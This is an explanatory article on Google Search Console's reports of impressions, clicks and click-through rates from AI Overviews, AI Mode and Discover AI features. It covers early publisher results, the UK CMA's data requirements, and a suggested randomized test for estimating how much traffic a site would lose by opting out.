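Google explains how to use the new figures in the guide for website owners, which it revised when it removed its older page on AI features. Schwartz (2026) quotes the changes in *Google Search Consolidated Its AI Documentation*. Google suggests looking for pages with a relatively high CTR and working out what could be applied to other pages, such as how they deal with related questions people might have. It also recommends comparing a recent period with an earlier one, to distinguish pages that get clicks steadily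 from news or seasonal pages that do well briefly.

The second suggestion is more useful. A page with one click on five impressions has a CTR of 20%, but that could easily be luck. Even with plenty of data, a high rate may depend more on the question than on the page. A travel site that rewrote its page on capital cities to resemble its page on cheap flights probably wouldn't get many more clicks.

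### Query groups instead of single searches

In June, owners could see that a page had appeared in AI answers but not what people had asked. Query groups provide some of this information. Google says they "organize searches into digestible topics", and they show owners what users were searching for when the site appeared in an AI feature. The gardening site's owner might see one group for lawn weeds and another for moss, each containing many differently worded questions.

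Google's description refers to users' own searches, not the related ones the AI model produces. If someone asks how to fix a weedy lawn and Google finds the site by searching for herbicides, the group should reflect the question about the lawn. The site's owner would learn what the user wanted to know, but not which related search led Google to the page.

Search Console already had query groups for ordinary searches. Google introduced them in October 2025 in the simplified Insights report, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Query Groups Report Comes To Google Search Console Insights*. In Google's example, its site for website owners had lost 9% of its clicks on topics related to search engine optimisation but gained 228% on "core web vitals", a set of measures of how well pages load and respond. Such a change would have been much harder to spot in a long list of single searches.

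Google uses AI to form these groups and warns that they may change over time. Only sites with a large volume of searches could get them. If the AI version works the same way, owners of small sites may not see any groups, and everyone else will have to be careful when comparing a group's clicks over time. Suppose the lawn weeds group brings 300 clicks in one month. The next month, Google moves the questions about clover, which account for 80 of those clicks, into a new group. The old group falls to 220 clicks, although the site has as many visitors as before.

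Google's guide says the Insights report also includes the groups for AI searches. It suggests using groups that are "trending up" as ideas for new articles, since they may reflect what a site's audience is becoming interested in. A sudden rise could also mean that Google has started showing AI answers for more searches on a topic people were already interested in.

Google said it didn't list individual searches because so many are "one-of-a-kind" that it couldn't show them and still meet its privacy standards. This is a serious concern, particularly for the long questions people ask in AI Mode. Somebody might ask whether they can stay in their flat in Leeds after their husband moves out in March. If the answer linked to a small local law firm and the firm could see the search, it could perhaps work out who had asked, especially if that person later became a client.

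But the argument doesn't apply to every search. Many people presumably type short questions such as "how to get rid of moss", which couldn't identify them. The ordinary Performance report lists individual searches, and AI Overviews appear for some of them. Google could have listed the common searches in the generative AI report and grouped the rest. The list would omit much of AI Mode, so owners would still need the groups, but they could check what at least some of the groups contained.

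### AI impression share

The last addition is AI impression share. In its guide, Google tells owners to check it by topic, so it seems meant for use with the query groups.

Google has long used the term "impression share" in advertising, where it means the impressions an advertisement received divided by the number it could have received. If the AI figure works in a similar way, the gardening site would have a share of 15% if it received 300 of a possible 2,000 impressions on lawn weeds.

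That would be new, because the other figures in Search Console describe only the owner's site. For example, if the site's impressions doubled to 600 while the possible number rose to 6,000, its share would fall to 10%. The owner would know that impressions grew because Google showed more AI answers on the subject, and that the site appeared in a smaller share of them.

A site's share depends heavily on the denominator. If it is the number of AI answers on a topic, a site that appears in all of them has a share of 100%. If it is the number of times Google showed a link to any site, and each answer links to four sites, the same site has a share of only 25%. A share of 20%, which would be modest by the first method, would then be excellent.

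Neither version would measure visits, so a publisher that relies on advertising would probably learn more from the number of clicks on each topic. A company that mainly wants people to recognise its name may still care about the share.

### What owners still can't see

The Search version of the report combines clicks from AI Overviews and AI Mode, as it already did with impressions. A site owner whose AI clicks rise can't tell which of the two the extra visitors came from.

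Publishers have to read AI impressions and clicks in Search Console or download them by hand. Wilson-Beales found on launch day that the figures aren't available through Search Console's application programming interface (API), which lets other programs request data. Many agencies and publishers use the API to fill their own charts and databases. Google had announced new filtering and reporting options for the API the month before, according to the archive of its blog for site owners.

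This hardly matters for someone with one blog, but an agency with 50 clients would have to make 100 downloads to get all their Search and Discover reports, then repeat them the following week. A large newspaper also faces the 1,000-row limit. It can use a page filter to download one section at a time, but the download will still be incomplete for any section with more than 1,000 articles in AI answers.

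Downloaded files contain a zero where Search Console shows a dash or similar mark for an unavailable value, as Google noted on the help page in June. If this also applies to CTR, a page without a valid rate would look like one that people saw but didn't click. Leaving out rows without impressions, or dividing total clicks by total impressions, would keep these zeros from lowering an average CTR.

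Wilson-Beales considers Top Stories the biggest gap in the report. Google's help pages don't explain whether the report counts clicks on Top Stories headlines inside an AI Overview. The definition of a click as a visit from an AI feature seems to include them, but Google may treat Top Stories as a separate feature even when it appears inside an AI Overview.

The difference could be large for a newspaper. Suppose an AI Overview about an election links to the paper's article as a source and shows the same article in Top Stories. Out of 1,000 people who see it, 10 click on the source link and 40 on the headline. The CTR is 5% if Google counts both and 1% if it counts only the source link. An editor who sees 5% might believe that readers of AI summaries are eager to learn more, when most of the clicks came from people choosing a headline as they did before AI Overviews existed.

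Wilson-Beales suggests choosing ten stories with a high CTR in AI features, searching for their topics while they are still in the news, and saving screenshots of where the links appear. This check won't show how Google counts the clicks, but a newspaper that never finds its headlines inside an AI Overview probably doesn't need to worry about the counting method.

The help pages don't state whether the main Discover totals include the figures for Discover's AI features, so Wilson-Beales warns against adding the two sets of figures or subtracting one from the other. If the main report shows 100,000 impressions and the AI report shows 60,000, AI features account for 60% of the site's Discover impressions if the main total includes them, or 37.5% of 160,000 if it doesn't. Either way, a site owner can still see how many clicks come from Discover's AI features and track the number from month to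 month.

### The launch and the UK list

The CMA's notes set out which figures it expects Google to give publishers by 3 December. Most of them were in Search Console two days early:

| What the CMA expects | What Google provided |
|---|---|
| Impressions in AI features | Yes, since June |
| Where Google credits the publisher | Partly: by page, without the position of the link |
| Clicks from AI features | Yes, since 1 December |
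| CTR | Yes, as clicks divided by impressions |
| Figures separate from ordinary results | Yes, in separate reports |
| Access through a common platform | Yes, in Search Console |
| A way to identify AI visits on arrival | Unconfirmed |

The second row depends on what the CMA means by "where". If a list of the pages Google links to is enough, Google has provided it. The CMA had accepted combined figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode, so the lack of separate figures isn't a shortfall. It also hadn't asked for data on single searches, and its list doesn't mention query groups or AI impression share.

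The CMA counts hobby bloggers as publishers, but Google doesn't show the report to sites with too few AI impressions. Some bloggers therefore have no figures, though they can safely assume that very little traffic is at stake.

The last row matters most, because the click column can't show a newspaper whether visitors from AI features subscribe more often than other visitors. The newspaper would need the referral labels that the CMA asked for to find that out.

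On 12 November, Google published a help page on recognising visits from Search. *Google Explains How To Identifying Traffic From Google Search* (Schwartz, 2026) describes its method, which uses the referrer, the address that shows where a visitor came from. If a site's visitor statistics or server records store the referrer, the owner can pick out the visits whose referrer belongs to Google. *Google Explains How To Find Search Traffic In Analytics & Logs* (Southern, 2026) notes that the page lists the values to look for. The page also explains why some visits have no referrer and why the resulting count may differ from the one in Search Console.

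The method identifies visits from Google Search, but Schwartz's article mentions no separate value for AI features. In 2023 Mueller expected visits from the first AI answers to carry the normal Google referrer. If they still do, a newspaper with 22,000 visits from Search can identify all of them as coming from Google and can see in Search Console that about 2,000 came from AI features. But it can't tell which 2,000, so it can't find out how many of those people subscribed.

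Google's revised guide for AI search now links to information on identifying Search visits. Google may therefore regard the November help page as part of its answer to the CMA, though the page is useful to site owners either way. If Google does not label AI visits separately, it will have to explain why in the compliance report due in January.

### Why Google released the data when it did

Merca2's *Google abre a los editores de todo el mundo los datos* (2026), a Spanish news report from the day after the launch, noted that publishers worldwide were getting the click data before the CMA's deadline. Google said in its announcement that it wanted to help websites adapt to "all the ways people are searching", and the dates alone don't show that it released the clicks because of the CMA.

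The deadline is a good explanation for why British publishers got clicks by the first days of December. But Google had also promised in June to add more figures over time, and Schwartz's point about the holidays would be a reason for an early December release even without a deadline.

The UK rule is a weaker explanation for the worldwide release, because Google could have limited the new columns to AI answers shown in the UK. Perhaps a single version was simpler to build and maintain, or Google expected other regulators to demand the same data. It may also have thought the figures would support its claims about AI traffic. The dates are consistent with any or all of these reasons.

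## December 2026: what the first click figures show

Google added clicks to the generative AI report on 1 December 2026 and published a comparison of click-through rates (CTRs) the same day. According to Loew, 50% of sites that get daily impressions in Google's AI search features have a higher CTR there than in Search overall. Site owners could now compare the two rates for their own sites, and several published their results within a week. Some sites had a much higher CTR in AI features than in Search overall, and others had a much lower one.

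### Google's 50% figure

If half of these sites have a higher CTR in AI features, the other half have the same CTR or a lower one. The figure sounds like good news because it follows Google's claim that AI features send "billions of clicks" to the web every week.

Every site counts equally in this figure, whatever its size. *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad* (Schwartz, 2026) covers about ten sites, one of which had 92.8% of their combined AI impressions. In a count like Google's, that site would have no more weight than the smallest one. AI features could therefore have a higher CTR on half of all sites and still have a far lower CTR across all the links Google shows. The figure also leaves out sites that appear in AI features only occasionally, which probably include many small blogs.

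A higher CTR doesn't necessarily bring many visits either. A site with 30 AI impressions a day and a 10% CTR gets three visits a day from them.

The two rates Google compares overlap, because "Search overall" includes the AI figures, as Google explained when it launched the report in June. This makes the gap between them look smaller than it is but doesn't change which is higher. How Google counts impressions matters more. Ordinary results get impressions even when people never scroll down to them, which lowers the overall CTR and may be part of the reason some sites are in the better half. Follow-up questions in AI Mode can have the opposite effect.

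*Search Console AI Clicks* (Sanchez, 2026) also quotes a figure from Google's announcement that nearly a third of clicks from AI features in Search take people to a site they haven't visited from Search in the past year. That's encouraging for a newspaper looking for new subscribers, but without the same figure for ordinary results, readers can't tell whether AI features are better at introducing people to new sites. Some of these visitors may also know the site already and normally open it from a bookmark.

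### What site owners found

Schwartz's sample is the largest of the early ones, with 165 million AI impressions and about 250,000 clicks, a CTR of 0.15%. That rate is low mostly because of one very large site, which had 68.5% of the clicks and a CTR of about 0.11%. The other sites together had a CTR of about 0.66%. Individual sites ranged from 0.09% to 4.74%, and half were below 1%.

On launch day, Southern (2026) reported in *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* that, across ten sites, people clicked on links in AI Overviews and AI Mode less than half as often as in web search. This is consistent with Google's 50% figure because a single rate for ten sites can depend heavily on the largest of them, as in Schwartz's sample, even if AI features do better on several of the others.

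Schwartz also ran polls on X and LinkedIn, asking SEO professionals which of their two click-through rates was higher. Those with a higher rate in the main Performance report slightly outnumbered those with a higher rate in the generative AI report. This fits Google's figure reasonably well, but people with a striking result may have been more likely to answer, and the polls were still open when he described them.

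On Schwartz's own site, Search Engine Roundtable, the CTR was 0.7% in AI features and 0.4% overall. Shepard had estimated similar rates for his site, 0.9% and 0.4%, when he opted out of AI features that autumn. *Google's Generative AI Click Reports In GSC* (Haynes, 2026) also uses its author's own data. Sites by and for people in the search industry may be unusual, since some of their readers probably study AI answers for work and click the links to see where they go.

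Wilson-Beales found that the AI CTR was usually lower than the overall rate on the publisher sites he checked, so Google's statement wasn't true of most of them. He adds that his sites aren't a fair sample of the web and that Google may still be right. On the typical site, AI features brought a noticeable minority of the clicks from Search.

Wilson-Beales also compared two periods and found that AI impressions rose on every site, while the AI CTR fell on most of them. RevScope's *Google's AI Overviews cut clicks to websites by 40%* (2026) cites a panel of 20 million mostly American search terms, kept by the data company DataForSEO. AI Overviews appeared for 5.9% of the terms in September 2024 and for 61.4% in August 2026. Rare and popular terms count equally in the panel, so these are shares of terms rather than of searches. If Google was still adding AI answers that autumn, most sites would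 have gained AI impressions without changing anything, and their CTR could have fallen because people seldom click in the newly added searches. Since impressions rose, the lower CTR doesn't necessarily mean that these publishers lost visits.

The gap was widest in Discover. On most of the publisher sites that Wilson-Beales checked, AI features accounted for a large part of the impressions there but a much smaller part of the clicks. He says this may be because the AI text tells people enough of the story that they don't open it, or because Google adds AI text to stories that wouldn't have attracted many clicks anyway. The report can't show which is right. He suggests taking the stories with the most AI impressions, comparing each one's AI CTR with its overall Discover CTR for the same dates, and looking for what the stories with the widest gaps have in common, such as their subject or a headline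 that gives away the ending.

Small businesses had much better results, at least at BlakSheep Creative, the web agency where Sanchez works. These are the CTRs for five of its clients from 5 September to 4 December 2026:

| Client | AI features | Search overall |
|---|---:|---:|
| Vehicle title and registration service | 2.8% | 1.45% |
| Trash can cleaning company | 2.4% | 1.52% |
| Bail bonds company | 1.8% | 1.05% |
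| Commercial cleaning company | 1.6% | 0.41% |
| Portable storage company | 1.2% | 0.25% |

The title service got 1,710 clicks on 60,500 AI impressions. According to Sanchez, those were about half of its clicks from Google. Its overall CTR implies about 236,000 total impressions, so only about a quarter came from AI features.

The five companies are the clients with enough AI traffic to compare. If that means enough clicks, the selection favours AI features, because a site with thousands of AI impressions and hardly any clicks would be left out. The agency also sells search marketing, so it has an interest in showing that AI answers bring customers. Some of the overall rates are also very low. The storage company gets one click for every 400 impressions in Search overall, so its AI CTR is almost five times as high but still only 1.2%.

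### Why the results differ

Southern (2026), in *Google AI CTR Beat Regular CTR By Page Type, Except On Homepages*, reported that AI features had a lower CTR than regular results site-wide, but a higher CTR on the same pages for every page type except homepages. The mix of pages on a site partly explains this difference.

Both can be true if AI features mostly link to pages that get few clicks anyway. Here is an invented shop with two types of page:

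| | AI impressions | AI clicks | AI CTR | Ordinary impressions | Ordinary clicks | Ordinary CTR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Advice articles | 9,000 | 90 | 1% | 10,000 | 80 | 0.8% |
| Product pages | 1,000 | 40 | 4% | 10,000 | 300 | 3% |
| Both types | 10,000 | 130 | 1.3% | 20,000 | 380 | 1.9% |

AI features have a higher CTR than ordinary results for both articles and products, but a lower CTR for the shop as a whole. This is because articles, which people rarely click on wherever they appear, make up nine-tenths of the AI impressions but only half of the ordinary ones. An owner looking only at the bottom row might wrongly conclude that people avoid links in AI answers. Seer Interactive noticed something similar in 2025, when AI Overviews appeared mostly on searches that already got few clicks.

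Homepages may be an exception because people who search for a site by name usually click through to its homepage. These searches raise a well-known site's overall CTR but probably add little to its AI figures, since Pew found that short searches seldom brought up an AI Overview. Few people search for a local storage company by name, so these searches raise its overall CTR less, and its AI CTR looks better next to its overall CTR.

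This would explain why publishers and small businesses got such different results, but it's conjecture. The generative AI report doesn't list individual searches, so an owner can't exclude name searches from both rates. As a rough substitute, the owner can compare the rates for a section of the site without the homepage.

The click rate probably also depends on what people need from a site. An AI answer can explain how bail works, but somebody whose brother is in jail still has to find a company that will post it. For many news stories, the reader only wants a summary. Schwartz thinks the rate depends on the search, the content and whether the AI answer leaves a reason to click. That's plausible, but comparing five small companies with a group of publishers can't confirm it, because they differ in too many other ways.

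Wilson-Beales sorted the pages with the most AI clicks on two sites by publication date and found that recent news articles had a higher AI CTR than older ones. But recent articles also had a higher CTR in Search overall, so people may simply be more willing to click on something new, whether or not it appears in an AI feature. Older articles still received a useful share of the AI clicks to those pages, which matters to a newspaper deciding whether to keep its archive up to date.

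Wilson-Beales therefore advises publishers to compare each section's AI CTR with that section's overall CTR instead of the site's average. In the invented shop, this would show that AI links have a slightly higher CTR than ordinary ones for both articles and products.

### A higher CTR with fewer visits

Even a fair comparison of the two rates can't show whether AI answers have cost a site visits. Suppose that a site gets 1,000 impressions in a month. On 800 of them there is no AI feature, and the site gets 20 clicks. On the other 200, an AI feature links to the site, and 10 people click on the link. Before Google showed AI answers for these 200 searches, they brought the site 14 clicks:

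| | Impressions | Clicks before AI answers | Clicks now | CTR now |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Without an AI feature | 800 | 20 | 20 | 2.5% |
| With an AI feature | 200 | 14 | 10 | 5% |
| Search overall | 1,000 | 34 | 30 | 3% |

The site has a CTR of 5% in AI features and 3% overall, which puts it in the better half of Google's figure. It has still lost 4 visits, because its CTR for these 200 searches fell from 7% to 5%. People were already more likely to click on the site after these searches than after others.

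Search Console shows the owner the impressions and the current clicks, but not the 14. An old Performance report might show that the site once had 34 clicks in a month. But searches, rankings and seasons all change, so the fall from 34 to 30 wouldn't prove that AI answers were the cause.

A site can also end up in the worse half even though it gained visits. Suppose another site has the same 800 impressions and 20 clicks in ordinary results. It never used to appear for the other 200 searches, because it ranked on the third page. AI features now link to it in those searches, and 2 people click. Its AI CTR is 1%, below its overall CTR of 2.2%, but it has two visits it wouldn't otherwise have had.

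In a real report, the 800 impressions would also include searches where the AI answer linked only to other sites. The generative AI report leaves these out because it counts only links to the owner's site. Suppose such answers reduced the first site's clicks by another 8, so that the 800 impressions brought 12 instead of 20. Its overall CTR would then be 2.2% instead of 3%, while its AI CTR would still be 5%. The more visits a site loses to AI answers that don't link to it, the more easily its AI CTR exceeds its overall CTR.

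Outside research doesn't give the missing number for an individual site. Agarwal and Sen's experiment found that AI Overviews cut clicks to outside websites by about 40% on the searches where they appear, but that is an average for all outside websites together. A site with a prominent link in the AI Overview may have lost much less than 40%, and a site without a link may have lost more. RevScope concludes that a ranking now brings 40% fewer visits on those searches, which would mean that a site with 10 clicks today had about 17 before. That estimate may be too high or too low for any particular site.

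### Clicks at risk and clicks lost

The new figures are more useful for deciding whether to opt out. Wilson-Beales tells publishers to add up their AI clicks from Search and Discover and show the total for each section to whoever makes the decision. A publisher that opts out risks losing these clicks. BlakSheep's title service got 1,710 of them in three months from Search alone, about half of its clicks from Google. A publisher that gets only a small share of its clicks this way risks much less by opting out.

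A site that opts out would probably lose only some of the clicks at risk, because some people would reach it through ordinary results instead. In the first example, 10 clicks are at risk. After the site opts out, Google still shows an AI answer for the 200 searches, but with links to other sites. If 4 of the 10 visitors scroll down and find the site anyway, it loses 6 clicks.

Opting out may also bring back a few people who used to read the AI answer and leave. If the answer gets worse without the site's content, perhaps 1 of them will click on the ordinary result, and the net loss would be 5 clicks. To gain clicks overall, the site would need more than 10 from ordinary results on these searches. It got 14 when there was no AI answer above them, so a gain seems unlikely while one is still there.

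How many people come back depends a lot on how well the site ranks in ordinary results for the same searches. The second site, on the third page, would probably lose both of its AI clicks. The average position in Search Console isn't enough to tell how well a site ranks in ordinary results, because links in AI Overviews also affect it. Searching for a few of the site's main topics and checking where it appears in the ordinary results gives a better idea.

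The effect of opting out is harder to predict in Discover. If Google replaces the AI cards with ordinary ones, a publisher whose AI cards get few clicks could gain readers. If Google shows another publisher's story instead, the publisher loses the few clicks it had. Publishers can't tell from the click figures which would happen.

### A test to estimate the loss

A site owner can estimate the net effect by opting out part of the site and comparing it with the rest. Each part needs its own folder or subdomain. A newspaper might have ten such sections, including travel, recipes, money and gardening.

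The owner first pairs sections whose clicks have risen and fallen together and that get a similar share of their clicks from AI features. The owner then tosses a coin to decide which section in each pair opts out. Without the coin toss, an editor might choose the sections that were already doing badly, and the owner would mistake their decline for an effect of the opt-out.

Next, the owner compares total clicks from Search in the two groups before and during the test. AI clicks alone are no use here, because they fall to zero in the excluded sections whatever readers do. The results might look like this:

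| | Clicks in the eight weeks before | Clicks in eight weeks of testing |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sections that stay in | 2,000 | 1,900 |
| Sections that opt out | 2,000 | 1,710 |

Clicks to the sections that stayed in fell 5%, perhaps because of the season. Clicks to the sections that opted out would probably have fallen by the same percentage, to about 1,900, so opting out reduced them by about 190. If AI features had brought those sections 300 clicks in the earlier period, the features would have brought about 285 during the test. In that case, the site lost two-thirds of these and recovered the equivalent of the other third through ordinary results.

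The estimate is rough because there are so few clicks. Chance alone could easily move it by 80 or 90, and the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 360. A newspaper with ten times the traffic and the same pattern would have an estimated loss of 1,900 clicks and a range of roughly 1,400 to 2,400, which is enough to show that most of the clicks at risk would disappear. Smaller sites can run the test for longer, or swap the groups after eight weeks and run it again. Swapping also helps to show whether one group was going to decline anyway.

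The groups can affect each other. If the travel section opts out, Google may link to a travel article in the money section instead. The site keeps the click, but it counts in the test as a loss for one group and a gain for the other, which makes opting out look worse than it is. Choosing sections with little overlap and tracking the total for the whole site both reduce the problem. Once Google lets owners opt out individual pages, a publisher could assign hundreds of articles at random instead of a few sections, though overlapping articles would still need to go in the same group.

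A newspaper should also count the subscriptions that each group of sections brings in, since it may lose several subscribers or none when it loses 190 clicks. It should compare Discover traffic separately, because a section could lose visits from Search and gain them from Discover.

Even a very large test of this kind measures only the effect of opting out. Google shows AI answers above the ordinary results for both groups, so both lose the visits those answers displace.
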